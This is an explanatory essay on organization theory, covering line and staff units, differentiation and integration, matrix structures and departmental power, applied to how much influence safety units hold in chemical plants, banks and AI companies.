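# When Safety Units Gain or Lose Influence in Firms: Differentiation, Integration and Staff Power

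## Line units, staff units and the meaning of influence

A firm's safety function is the people whose job is to find and reduce the harm the firm's work could cause. Chemical plants, banks and AI companies all have one under some name. Its members usually advise rather than command the people who make and sell the product, so their effect depends on whether others act on the advice. Organization researchers have studied such specialist units since the 1950s. They have asked how much the specialists should differ from the people they advise, how a firm can keep the two groups working together, and where a department's power comes from.

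In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a product on Friday. On Wednesday a safety specialist finishes testing it and concludes that it should not ship because of a fault. The head of the product disagrees because the fault looks rare to her, customers are waiting, and her engineers can fix it within two weeks. Both positions are reasonable, and the chief executive, who could settle the disagreement, has about ten minutes to consider it.

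### Line and staff

The product head runs a line unit, which makes or sells what the firm exists to provide. The specialist belongs to a staff unit, which advises, checks or serves line units without commanding them. The terms come from armies, where advisers sit beside the chain of command. The reference entry *Line–and–Staff Organizations* uses a company's legal adviser as its example of staff. AccountingTools' *Line and staff organizational structure* adds internal auditors and risk managers, and notes that firms tend to lay off staff personnel first in a downturn because output continues without them.

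Safety specialists can finish less of their work alone than most other staff can. An accountant, for example, can close the books without changing how anyone else spends the day. Rae and Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University who present a podcast on safety research, say a safety specialist decides little beyond some policy drafts, the content of safety training and the classification of incidents. Provan describes the rest of the job as "almost 99% influence". *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, quotes the management scholar Thibault Daudigeos's 2013 definition of staff professionals as people who solve organizational problems with professional knowledge and lack "the legitimacy of rank". Provan's figure is a practitioner's rough guess, but it fits that definition.

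Formal authority is a right under the firm's rules to decide, approve or stop something. Staff units can hold some of it, and management textbooks distinguish four grades. At the weakest, the product head may ignore the safety specialist altogether. Under compulsory consultation, she must hear the specialist out before a launch but may then go ahead anyway. Under concurrent authority, the launch needs both their signatures. Under functional authority, the safety unit decides matters within its own field, such as which tests every product must pass.

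Influence is the degree to which a unit changes decisions from what they would otherwise have been. It doesn't require formal authority, since a specialist without any can still change a decision by persuading the product head informally. Formal authority doesn't guarantee influence either, because a specialist whose signature is required for a launch may sign everything.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why the person with the right to decide may not control the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects and can carry out at most one. Each spends effort to learn what the projects would bring, and the boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best; otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes,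 because she might pick a worse one herself. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e, and in those cases has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. For example, if an overloaded boss learns the facts 20% of the time and her subordinate 90% of the time, the subordinate decides in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) without any right to do so.

The boss expects to gain E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, minus the cost of her effort. B is the profit from her favourite project, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite project serves her. The closer α is to 0, the less she gains by deferring to the subordinate.

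The Friday dispute differs from this model in two ways. The chief executive hears from two informed subordinates who contradict each other. Also, an uninformed boss in the model does nothing without advice, whereas a firm that has set a launch date launches if it learns nothing more. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Two days before a launch, the subordinate who gains authority is probably the one defending the plan.

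H2tools (2025), a hydrogen-safety website, presents a similar case. A process safety coordinator objected to postponing the proof tests of safety instrumented systems, the automatic equipment that shuts a process down when it leaves its safe range. The others at the meeting dismissed the objection, though few of them understood the technical issues. Their lack of knowledge ought to have made them defer to the coordinator, but they seem to have based their decision on the schedule instead.

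### What safety functions do

The law requires much of the safety work in a chemical plant. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to compile written information about a hazardous process before they analyse what could go wrong with it. The Teamsters' *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*, a trade union's guide to the same standard, also lists checks on critical equipment, written procedures for managing change, incident investigation and compliance audits. The plant's nearest equivalent to the Friday launch is the pre-startup safety review. Under the federal wording reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, this review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that workers have finished their training, and that someone has resolved or carried out the hazard analysis's recommendations before hazardous substances enter a new plant.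 A plant manager who started on Friday with a recommendation still open would be breaking the rule as well as going against the specialist.

The equivalent in a bank is the risk function. Its staff estimate how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, propose limits, and check whether lenders and traders stay within them. The harm they try to prevent would fall mainly on the bank, its depositors and its creditors, so a risk manager can appeal to the firm's own interest more easily than a specialist who is concerned with people living next to a plant.

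AI companies have assembled their safety functions recently, and the work is more mixed. Part of it is testing models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies emerging risks of this sort (a "red team" attacks its own side's system to find its weaknesses), and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run further tests.

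Other staff build safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and access controls for trusted users. Anthropic has a research team for this work and a larger Safeguards organization, which builds the protections into the product and maintains the rules for users. OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that write usage policies, watch how people use the models, and act against violations.

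The division between line and staff is less clear in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of training, for example to make models more honest about their own actions. A researcher who does this is changing the product, much as an engineer in a line unit would, but may still have no say over the release date.

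Launch review comes closest to the Friday argument. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic's written policy gives more authority to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for approving the relevant development and deployment decisions. In the textbook grades of staff authority, OpenAI's group has a right to advise, while Anthropic's officer has something like concurrent authority.

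Launch is also a late point to object, because an AI model can do damage before anyone sells it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safety work for each stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while employees use a model, and protections against misuse after release. The teams that respond to monitoring alerts also have a limited right to stop work. According to OpenAI's August account, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

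### Three ways to place the specialists

A firm has to decide whom its safety specialists answer to. The basic arrangements look like this, with an arrow for "reports to":

```
Central unit:         specialist → head of safety → chief executive

Embedded specialist:  specialist → product head   → chief executive

Dual reporting:       specialist → product head   → chief executive
                      specialist → head of safety → chief executive
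```

Construction firms use both single-line versions, and RMIT University's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry* describes a project to compare them. According to the review by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, specialists in a central unit can challenge a line manager more freely, and the manager finds their advice harder to disregard. But they are further from the work and may miss decisions made in passing. Embedded specialists are present for those decisions, but they may hesitate to raise a concern that reflects badly on the person they report to, and over time their job can shrink to producing the paperwork that protects that person.

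Dual reporting, which management writers call a matrix, is meant to keep specialists close to the business while restoring some of their independence. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued for a version of it in The Chemical Engineer (2024). He wants technical specialists to take an active part in business units but also report separately to a chief engineer or risk officer, who reports directly to the chief executive. He reasons that people who understand a danger usually report to fairly junior business managers, so their warnings go no higher.

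There is little evidence for any of this. The Safety and Health Innovation Network found one relevant study in construction, by Jimmie Hinze in 2002. On US projects where the safety specialist reported to the site manager, the average accident rate was higher than on projects where the specialist reported to a senior safety manager or to head office. That agrees with Hopkins, but the same pattern would appear if companies that already took safety seriously were more likely to have specialists report to a senior safety manager or head office. Accident rates also don't directly measure whose advice changed decisions.

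### How researchers measure influence

The simplest way to measure a department's influence is to ask managers and specialists in a questionnaire how much say it has, or how well its attempts at persuasion work. In an Australian survey by Madigan and colleagues in 2022, managers rated reasoned argument as the most effective approach a safety specialist can take, and appeals to rules and regulations as among the least effective. The specialists also thought poorly of appeals to rules but kept using them. Rae doubts that surveys can establish what people do to influence each other, because people are not very aware of it. This problem is worse when influence depends on going unnoticed. In a large French construction company, Daudigeos watched safety specialists control the flow of information about incidents and present the same proposal as a financial, legal or moral matter depending on the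 listener. A manager influenced in this way may sincerely rate the safety department as weak.

Signs of rank, such as pay, budget, reporting line and committee seats, are easier to collect. In a French survey cited by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, 44% of safety specialists had no place in management committee meetings, which is some indication of their standing. By contrast, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000, plus equity, for a head of preparedness, who would assess severe risks from new models. But pay partly reflects how scarce a skill is, and high rank can be insecure. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that by August 2026 the Financial Times had reported that the preparedness team was disbanded, which OpenAI disputes.

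A reporting line can be an equally misleading sign of influence. The mining company Anglo American had a corporate function responsible for catastrophic risks that reported to the chief executive, roughly as Hopkins recommends. Yet according to a submission to the Queensland Parliament's *Inquiry into coal mining industry safety*, the function failed to influence how the Grosvenor mine managed such risks, including methane explosions. The submission points to the company's structure, in which the corporate centre did not closely control the nearly self-governing businesses.

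The number of decisions changed is the measure closest to the definition of influence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control over advanced AI, prefer it to a count of launches stopped. They propose that companies publish how many decisions someone challenged and how many changed afterwards. They add that the challenge must come before the decision, because an objection logged later proves only that somebody heard it.

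Even when a firm clearly changes course, it can be hard to tell who was responsible. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. The company cited a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's account does not show whether a safety unit argued for the pause or whether any management would have had to pause after the incident.

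A veto that is never used is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which gives separate risk teams the authority to intervene in product launches. If such a team never intervenes, the product heads may know what it would refuse and bring it only products that will pass, in which case the veto is effective without being used. Or everyone may know that the team would never dare to intervene. The team's record would show no interventions in either case. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and a drill under outside observation would at least distinguish the two possibilities.

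Early influence leaves even less evidence. Rae and Provan distinguish advice given in person from the slower work of shaping habits and systems so that people choose the safer option when no specialist is present. If the specialist in the Friday case had persuaded the designers in March to leave out the risky feature, there would have been no dispute on Wednesday and nothing for a researcher to count. The measure misses this early influence, even though construction research suggests that risk controls work better the earlier a project takes safety into account. A count of late reversals can therefore make an effective unit look idle and give a good score to one that hears about every product two days before launch.

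A safety unit's effect on decisions may grow or disappear while its title, budget and veto stay the same. Under what conditions does such a unit change decisions, and when does it stop?

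## Theories of structure: why specialists must differ from the line and stay joined to it

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School argued in *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967) that a specialist unit improves decisions when its members see the work differently from the line and the firm has a reliable way for the two sides to reach a joint decision. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, places them in the contingency school, whose members held that the best structure for a firm depends on its surroundings.

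### How units grow apart

Lawrence and Lorsch start from the fact that a firm's departments deal with different parts of the outside world. In the manufacturers they studied, researchers dealt with science, salespeople with the market, and production managers with the technical and economic facts of running a plant. In some of these areas, information is more certain and people find out faster whether they were right. A production manager may know by evening whether the day's plan worked, while a researcher may wait years for a result.

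People adapt to the part of the world they deal with, and Lawrence and Lorsch describe four ways in which they do so:

- **Goals.** Salespeople care about customers, and production managers care about cost.
- **Time horizon.** People whose results arrive quickly think in days or weeks, and people whose results arrive slowly think in years.
- **Interpersonal style.** Some people put the task first and others put good relations with colleagues first. Lawrence and Lorsch expected the task to come first where work is either very certain or very uncertain, and relationships to matter more in between.
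- **Formality.** Predictable work suits detailed rules and frequent reviews, which get in the way of people who don't yet know what they will find.

Differentiation is the difference between units on these four dimensions. Integration is the quality of collaboration between units that must act together. Differentiation helps each unit with its own task, but it also makes joint decisions harder because the units have different goals and deadlines. Making the units alike would remove this friction, but at least one of them would then do its own job badly. Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that a firm with more differentiation needs stronger integrating devices, such as a liaison person or a joint team. They tested the idea in six industrial companies and found that the most successful achieved both differentiation and integration.

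The argument fits a safety unit well. A product head sees sales figures within days of a launch. A safety specialist who estimates a 1% chance of a serious accident learns almost nothing from a smooth launch, since that was likely anyway. She needs a longer time horizon than the product head because her evidence arrives more slowly.

Safety specialists also differ among themselves. An inspector who checks a chemical plant's relief valves against an engineering code has fairly certain information, and formal procedures suit the work. A researcher who studies whether an AI model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test has much less certain information and probably needs more freedom. By Lawrence and Lorsch's reasoning, a safety function that employs both kinds of people needs some internal differentiation, and so has its own problem of integration.

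Lawrence and Lorsch's theory gives a reason to keep a safety unit different from a product unit, but much less reason to expect that competition will push firms into doing so. They judged structures by economic performance, and a manufacturer with a poor research department will eventually lose customers to a better one. But the harm that a safety unit tries to prevent may be rare and may fall on people outside the firm, so a company could make good money for years with a safety unit that thinks just like its product unit.

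### What a shared boss, deadline and bonus do

The invented scores below rate a product unit and a safety unit from 1 to 10 on the four dimensions. The last two columns show the safety unit a year after the firm put both units under the product head, held both to the same launch date, and promised both a bonus for meeting it.

| Dimension | Product unit | Safety unit | Gap | Safety unit a year later | Gap a year later |
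|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals (1 = deliver the product, 10 = prevent harm) | 2 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Time horizon (1 = days, 10 = years) | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpersonal style (1 = task first, 10 = relationships first) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Formality (1 = few rules, 10 = many) | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 5 |

Nobody in this firm has told the safety specialists to care less about harm, but they stop proposing four-month tests because these no longer fit the schedule. Every fault they find puts their colleagues' bonus at risk as well as their own. The product head, who writes their appraisals, likes people who solve problems. By the end of the year the units get on very well, and a questionnaire about their collaboration would show a clear improvement. But the firm has lost the benefit of having people with a different view. Here, the specialist in the Friday dispute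 might never have run the test that found the fault.

The total gap doesn't show which unit moved. Suppose the firm had instead left the safety unit alone and tied the product head's bonus to accidents in the two years after a launch. Her unit's score for goals might rise from 2 to 4 and its score for time horizon from 2 to 5. The gap would fall from 20 to 15, and the firm would still have people who think in years. If the firm pushed much further, it might make the reverse mistake, and the product unit might start to neglect its customers.

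Adding up the scores also treats the four dimensions as equally important, and they may not be. A difference in goals is most of the reason for having a safety unit. A difference in formality may only mean that one side wants a twelve-page form and the other a short message, and a firm could probably narrow that difference without losing much.

### Galbraith's ladder

Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, explained that integrating devices have to carry information. In *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973) and a 1974 article, *Organization Design: An Information Processing View*, he defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the firm already has. If people knew everything at the start, they could agree on a plan and would have little to discuss afterward, but the less they know, the more they must tell each other while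 the work is under way.

A firm can reduce the information its units have to share. It can allow slack, such as a later deadline or a bigger budget, so that mistakes in one unit upset fewer plans in another. It can also make units self-contained, for example by giving every product its own safety specialist. Or it can increase the information it can handle, through better reporting systems or more contact between units. Galbraith warned that a firm which does none of this gets slack anyway, because projects run late, go over budget or turn out worse than planned. If a company refuses to move a launch date or spend more, the shortfall has to appear in the quality of the product. That shortfall can easily go unnoticed when it is a hazard nobody had time to test for.

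Galbraith arranged the devices roughly from least to most expensive. He expected a firm to add more expensive ones only as its uncertainty requires, and to keep using the cheaper ones.

**Rules** settle recurring questions in advance. If a company requires a heat test before any battery ships, nobody needs to discuss whether to run one. Rules are easy to apply, but they fail against hazards their writers did not foresee.

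**Hierarchy** handles these exceptions by sending them to a boss whom both units share, which takes up the boss's time. Suppose each product leads to two safety disputes a week, and each dispute takes half an hour to understand. With 3 products, the chief executive spends 3 hours a week on disputes, but with 20 products she would need 20 hours. She would probably cut each hearing to ten minutes instead, and so decide with less information. Galbraith's remedy for this overload is to set targets, such as a maximum failure rate, and let the units choose how to meet them. Fewer questions then reach the boss, although a target covers only the failures that somebody thought to measure.

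**Direct contact** means that the safety specialist and the product engineer talk without going through their bosses. It is quick, but each must know whom to call. They may also settle the matter in a way that causes trouble for a third team, for example by switching off a component it uses.

**A liaison role** gives one person the job of keeping two units in touch. A safety specialist might spend two days a week with the product engineers and hear about a risky feature in March. The firm pays for those two days and comes to depend on one person's attention and judgement.

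**A task force** brings people from several units together to solve one problem and then disbands. After a battery fire, for example, a firm might assign a chemist, a designer, a lawyer and a safety specialist to find the cause within a month. They put off their regular work to do this, and much of what they learn about working together goes unused when they return to it.

**A team** does the same for recurring problems. If eight people meet for two hours every week to review safety questions, the meetings take about 800 working hours a year. The members also need time to prepare and someone to lead them.

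**An integrating role** gives a person, or sometimes a whole department, the full-time job of getting other units to make decisions together. A launch safety manager, for example, could make sure that testers and engineers examine the same evidence in time to act on it. The role adds a salary, and the integrator has no authority over either side. Galbraith's next step is to give the integrator some formal power, such as a say over budgets. Line managers may resent this because it reduces their own power.

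**The matrix**, or dual reporting, is the highest level of integration between specialists and the line. The firm pays for two sets of managers and for the time they spend negotiating.

The Friday dispute shows why a firm may need liaison roles or teams as well as rules and hierarchy. Nobody had seen this type of fault before, so no rule could settle the question and it went straight to the chief executive, who had ten minutes for it. A liaison person or a standing team might have raised it weeks earlier, when a two-week repair would not have delayed anything.

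Galbraith's account leaves out disputes that more information cannot settle. Daft and Lengel (1986) separate uncertainty, which is a lack of information, from equivocality, which exists when people can read the same situation in several conflicting ways. If the product head and the specialist disagree about how often the fault occurs, another week of tests may resolve it. If they agree that it will injure one user in a million but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable, further tests won't help. Daft and Lengel argue that rules and reports supply missing facts well, but that to resolve equivocality people need to talk, ideally face to face, so they can work out what the question is. They also expect more equivocality between departments that differ more. A safety unit with the large gap in the table would therefore need meetings as well as a dashboard of test results.

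### The matrix and how it fails

The matrix came out of the American aerospace industry. Stuckenbruck (1979), in *The Matrix Organization*, explains that aerospace firms had many modest-sized projects that were too complex for one discipline. Top managers wanted a single person responsible for each project but did not want to pay for every project to become "a little empire of its own". So they left the specialists in their departments and lent them to project managers.

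*Matrix Organization Designs* (Galbraith, 1971) compares grouping people by specialism with grouping them by product. Grouping by specialism lets people keep up with their field and lets several products share a scarce expert. Grouping by product makes it easier to coordinate the work on that product and finish it on time. Galbraith treated the choice as a scale, with specialist managers in charge at one end, product managers in charge at the other, and the matrix in the middle, where both have about equal influence. A firm should move towards the specialist end if its technology requires deep expertise, and towards the product end if its products change quickly and their parts depend closely on each other. A fast-growing AI company has strong reasons to move in both directions.

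Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence were more cautious in their book *Matrix* (1977). They thought a firm should adopt the structure only under three conditions: outside pressure makes two concerns critical at once, people have a great deal of information to exchange, and the firm must share expensive or scarce resources. Safety work in a technology company often meets the last two. Whether it meets the first depends on the firm's customers, regulators and insurers. If they press for delivery every week but ask about safety once a year, the two bosses will be equal only while the chief executive insists on it.

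When a matrix works, the specialist doesn't have to win a disagreement with one boss on her own, because both bosses have to settle it. Suppose the product head in the Friday case tells the safety specialist to drop her objection. Under a single reporting line, where the product head decides her pay, the matter might end there. In a matrix she also tells the head of safety, and the two bosses must either agree or take the dispute to the chief executive together.

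In *Problems of Matrix Organizations* (1978), Davis and Lawrence described nine ways in which a matrix goes wrong. Two of them concern the division of power. In what they call anarchy, nobody is sure which boss decides what, so a specialist can receive two contradictory instructions or none. In a power struggle, one boss tries to take over the other's share. *Matrix management of projects and power struggles* (1994), a case study of a research laboratory, examines the theory that such struggles begin when the two sides hold conflicting norms about how the work should go, and people then break the agreed rules of conflict in ways that threaten the division of power. For example, a product head might lose an argument with the head of safety and then appeal privately to the chief executive.

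Other failures come from too much consultation. Managers may start to think that a matrix requires a group to make every decision, which Davis and Lawrence call "groupitis". Decisions then stall while people wait for one another's approval. Employees may also become so absorbed in internal negotiations that they neglect the outside world. These failures would also hurt safety work indirectly. If every small change needs two signatures, engineers will look for ways around the process, and they will probably use them for large changes too.

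A matrix may also have too little support from senior managers, or grow too large. Davis and Lawrence saw some matrices survive only at lower levels because senior managers had never accepted them, and others multiply into matrices within matrices. They also warned about the cost of the extra managers. Stuckenbruck likewise lists excessive overhead among the causes of a matrix's problems, along with anarchy and power struggles.

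The collapse of the matrix in a crisis is probably the most serious failure for a safety unit. When business turns bad, senior managers want quick decisions and lower costs, so they blame the matrix for delays and return to a single chain of command. Davis and Lawrence thought that many of these firms had managed badly in good times and then blamed the structure. The second reporting line may disappear when deadlines are tightest and the specialist most needs it. A race with a competitor can also make managers want a single boss, even if the firm isn't losing money.

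An early, harsher critique in McKinsey Quarterly concluded that the matrix "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". Its author was a consultant looking for alternatives, so that judgement carries limited weight. Davis and Lawrence broadly favoured the matrix but still advised firms to avoid it if a simpler structure would do.

### People on the boundary

Most of Galbraith's devices rely on someone who belongs to one unit and spends much of the day with another. Organization researchers call this person a boundary spanner. Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker, in *Boundary Spanning Roles and Organization Structure* (1977), described boundary spanners who bring information into an organization and represent it to outsiders. Much of the paper's reasoning also applies to the boundary between a safety unit and a product unit.

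A boundary spanner has to filter, because passing everything on would overwhelm the people who receive it. Aldrich and Herker point out that boundary spanners often pass on their conclusions without the raw facts, and that the recipients can seldom check them. This gives boundary spanners power, but it also loses information. Suppose the safety unit runs 40 tests and its liaison tells the product head about the three that matter. In one of them, a fault appears to affect about one user in 10,000, though it could be one in 200. The liaison summarizes this as "rare". The product head may then argue in good faith that the fault is rare, without knowing how uncertain the estimate is.

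Staying joined to the line also takes translation. Michael Tushman argued in *Special Boundary Roles in the Innovation Process* (1977) that units develop their own languages and ways of sorting information, which make conversation faster inside the unit but more error-prone with outsiders. A safety specialist may use "severe" to mean a lasting injury, while a product engineer may use it to mean that customers cannot log in. Neither will notice the difference when reading the other's reports. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Managing the Innovation Process*, drawing on a 1977 book by the MIT researcher Thomas Allen, describes a related divide between scientists, who draw on published literature, and engineers, who draw more on knowledge held inside their firm. An AI company that hires safety researchers from universities has this divide among its own staff.

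Some units don't need an intermediary to communicate with others. In *External Communication and Project Performance*, Katz and Tushman (1979) studied gatekeepers, people in a research laboratory who gather information from outside and explain it to their colleagues. Gatekeepers helped projects whose problems were specific to the company. Projects on general scientific questions did better when all their members talked to outsiders directly, presumably because they already shared a language. In a related study of 61 projects in an industrial laboratory, Katz and Tushman (1979) also found that the better channel depended on the kind of work. Neither study concerned safety staff. If the pattern carries over, an alignment researcher and a model trainer who read the same papers should talk directly, while a toxicologist and a sales manager may need an intermediary.

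Belonging to two groups is also a strain. *Organizational Stress* (1964), by Robert Kahn and colleagues, connected boundary positions with conflicting demands. The product engineers want the liaison to get their work approved, while the safety unit wants her to report what the engineers would rather keep quiet. The engineers may stop talking in front of her if she reports a private remark, and her safety colleagues may decide that she has changed sides if she doesn't. Over time she may come to favor one group, most likely the one where she has her desk and her friends.

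Embedded specialists have this problem whatever their title, and a second reporting line adds to it by giving each group a formal claim on them. A firm can ease the strain somewhat by giving the job to two people, rotating specialists back to the central unit before their loyalties shift, or sending the full test results alongside the liaison's summary. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer must learn the product unit's language from scratch.

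### Specialist or integrator

In Lawrence and Lorsch's model, a safety unit can be a differentiated unit, with expert knowledge of hazards, that someone else must integrate with the line, or it can be the integrator that brings other units together. The people who test a product for faults are clearly specialists. A launch committee that reads their results, hears the product head and works towards a decision looks more like an integrator. Many safety units do both jobs, and the advice for one conflicts with the advice for the other.

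A specialist unit should stay different from the line, with its own goals, a long time horizon and pay that does not depend on the launch date. Lawrence and Lorsch give nearly the opposite advice for integrators. An effective integrator has goals, a time horizon and a working style about halfway between those of the units she connects, so that both sides find her reasonable. Her rewards should depend on how well the whole product does. Her influence should come from her knowledge, and she should bring conflicts into the open instead of smoothing them over or letting the stronger side win.

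On the invented scores, an integrator halfway between the two units would score 5.5 for goals, 5 for time horizon, 4.5 for style and 5 for formality, for a total gap of 10 points from each unit. The original safety unit is 20 points from the product unit, which makes it a good specialist but a poor go-between, since the product head will see it as the other side's advocate. A year after the reorganization, the safety unit is worse at both jobs. It is only 5 points from the product unit, too close to contribute a different view, and because it is 15 points from its former position, it is also too one-sided to mediate. The firm also no longer has a distinct safety view for anyone to mediate.

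The conflict between the two roles affects whom a firm hires and how it rewards them. If the firm needs an integrator, it should probably hire someone who has shipped products and let her share the credit when a product succeeds. If it needs a specialist, it should hire someone who knows the hazard deeply and not give her a launch bonus. A head of safety who accepts both jobs has to argue that a product is unsafe and then chair a meeting as a fair referee. She may soften her argument to protect her standing as referee, or press it and lose the product head's trust.

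The natural solution seems to be to have the safety unit make its case and someone else run the process. This costs another salary and adds another step before launch. It also risks a compromise that leaves the product unsafe, which Lawrence and Lorsch's manufacturers had less reason to fear. An integrator between sales and production can often settle on a somewhat later delivery at a somewhat higher price, but if a fault could kill people, a product halfway between the two positions may still be deadly. Open discussion can sometimes find a better option than a compromise. In the Friday case, for instance, the two sides might find that the product can ship on time with the faulty feature switched off. When no such option exists, one side has to give way.

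Lawrence and Lorsch expected an integrator to influence joint decisions through competence, because people who need to reach a good decision together will listen to someone who knows the subject. But an integrator has no authority to give orders, so a product head who needs nothing from the safety unit can skip the meeting.

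## Theories of power: why some departments get their way

Machine operators in France's state tobacco factories could not ignore the maintenance workers, even though those workers had no authority over them. The sociologist Michel Crozier, in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, traced this to machine breakdowns, the only important events in the factory that nobody could predict.

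### Crozier's maintenance workers

According to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024), Crozier began studying the factories in 1956 and preferred long interviews with people at every level to testing a ready-made theory. He found that rules covered almost everything. Jobs were assigned by seniority, so supervisors could not reward good workers or hold back bad ones. Even the director mostly applied regulations written by others.

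Breakdowns were frequent because the raw material varied. The rules specified in detail what should happen after a breakdown, including who would move to which post, but they could not determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. A short stop was only a nuisance to the operators. After an hour and a half, they had to work harder to make up the lost production. If the repair took longer still, the factory could send them to unpopular work at lower pay, or reshuffle the teams by seniority. Only the maintenance workers could spare them this, so the operators tried to please them. The supervisors' knowledge of supplies and paperwork gave them no power over the operators because it didn't help with a broken machine.

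The maintenance workers took care to stay indispensable. They got the plans and repair instructions removed from the workshops, adjusted each machine individually, and taught newcomers by word of mouth. Crozier's researchers found no written repair instructions in any of the three factories they studied, although head office had some. The one unforgivable offence was for an operator to try to adjust her own machine. Other factories in France and abroad handled similar breakdowns much better, which suggests that the maintenance workers had an interest in the problem staying difficult.

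The maintenance workers drew power from their leadership of the factory's unions as well as from their repair skill. A strike was unlikely to succeed without them, so the operators had a second reason to put up with their behaviour. No one regarded their power as legitimate, however. Crozier thought this made them insecure and helped explain why they attacked the supervisors so aggressively.

Crozier borrowed a definition of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl, by which A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This is close to the definition of influence used for safety units, and it makes power a feature of a relationship. In Crozier's account, A gains power over B when B's behaviour is predictable and A's is not. The operators had to follow the rules, while the maintenance workers could take ten minutes or two hours over a repair.

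The tobacco factories were an extreme case. Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the English edition, argues that controlling an uncertainty brings more power when few others remain. An AI company faces many, since its managers may not know whether a training run will work, whether enough chips will arrive, or what a competitor will release next week. The safety unit therefore competes with several other groups that control uncertainties, and it should expect less power than the maintenance workers had.

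### Strategic contingencies

Crozier's idea reached organization researchers in Canada through a textbook footnote. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalls reading that a forthcoming French book would connect power with the control of uncertainty, and proposing that the University of Alberta develop and test the idea. This led to strategic contingencies theory, which Hickson, Hinings and colleagues presented in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971) to explain why some departments have more say than others. They looked for the explanation in how a firm divides its work rather than in its managers' personalities.

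A strategic contingency is something other units depend on, so that whoever controls it gains power. A department gains this control through a combination of three conditions:

- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department deals with something unpredictable so that others can get on with their work. Merely facing uncertainty brings no power. A sales department in a wildly changing market has only a problem until it can forecast orders well enough for the factory to plan.
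- **Centrality.** This depends on how many other units need the department's work, and on how soon they would feel its absence.
- **Being hard to replace.** Nobody else, inside or outside the firm, can easily do the same job.

A department that lacks any one of these has little bargaining power. If the payroll office stopped work, the whole firm would notice by the end of the month, but the work is predictable and a contractor could take it over. A team that repairs servers copes with sudden failures that affect everyone within minutes, but it can't demand much if three outside companies offer the same service. An earthquake expert may answer difficult questions that nobody else in the firm understands, but she will have little influence if no other department uses her answers in its plans.

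How the conditions combine is less settled. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, compared the original theory with a modified one, in which control of a strategic contingency changes how strongly the other conditions affect power. Questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities partly supported the modified version. Under that version, a rare skill might add little to a department's power until it gives the department control of something others need.

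Hickson suggested that the 1971 paper became popular because it expressed "the intuitively obvious" in a usable form. But people can use an intuitive theory to explain any outcome afterward. If the safety unit wins an argument, someone can always say that it must have controlled an important contingency. To test the theory, a researcher has to score the three conditions before asking who has power. Hickson's team published its own test in 1974. It chose small breweries and then packaging factories because each had the same few departments, which allowed a fair comparison.

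### Scarce resources

Unlike Crozier and Hickson, who focused on uncertainty, Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer explained power by scarcity. Their approach, resource dependence, holds that power goes to whoever controls resources that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, describe how this works between organizations, where a supplier, customer or regulator has power over a firm if it controls something vital to the firm's operation. Salancik and Pfeffer applied the same reasoning inside organizations, beginning in 1974 with a study of university departments, for which outside grants were one such resource.

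In an AI company, for example, a manager who allocates computing capacity has power over every team that wants to train a model, even if nothing about the allocation is uncertain. A safety unit usually has to ask for computing capacity, staff and time, which puts it in the weaker position. It gains a resource of its own if large customers refuse to sign a contract until they have seen its test results, because it then helps to bring in revenue. But the firm may look for ways to need the unit less. Wry et al. note that resource dependence theory gave managers a list of strategies for diffusing, absorbing or co-opting outside constraints. A company might, for instance, persuade its customers to accept a shorter report.

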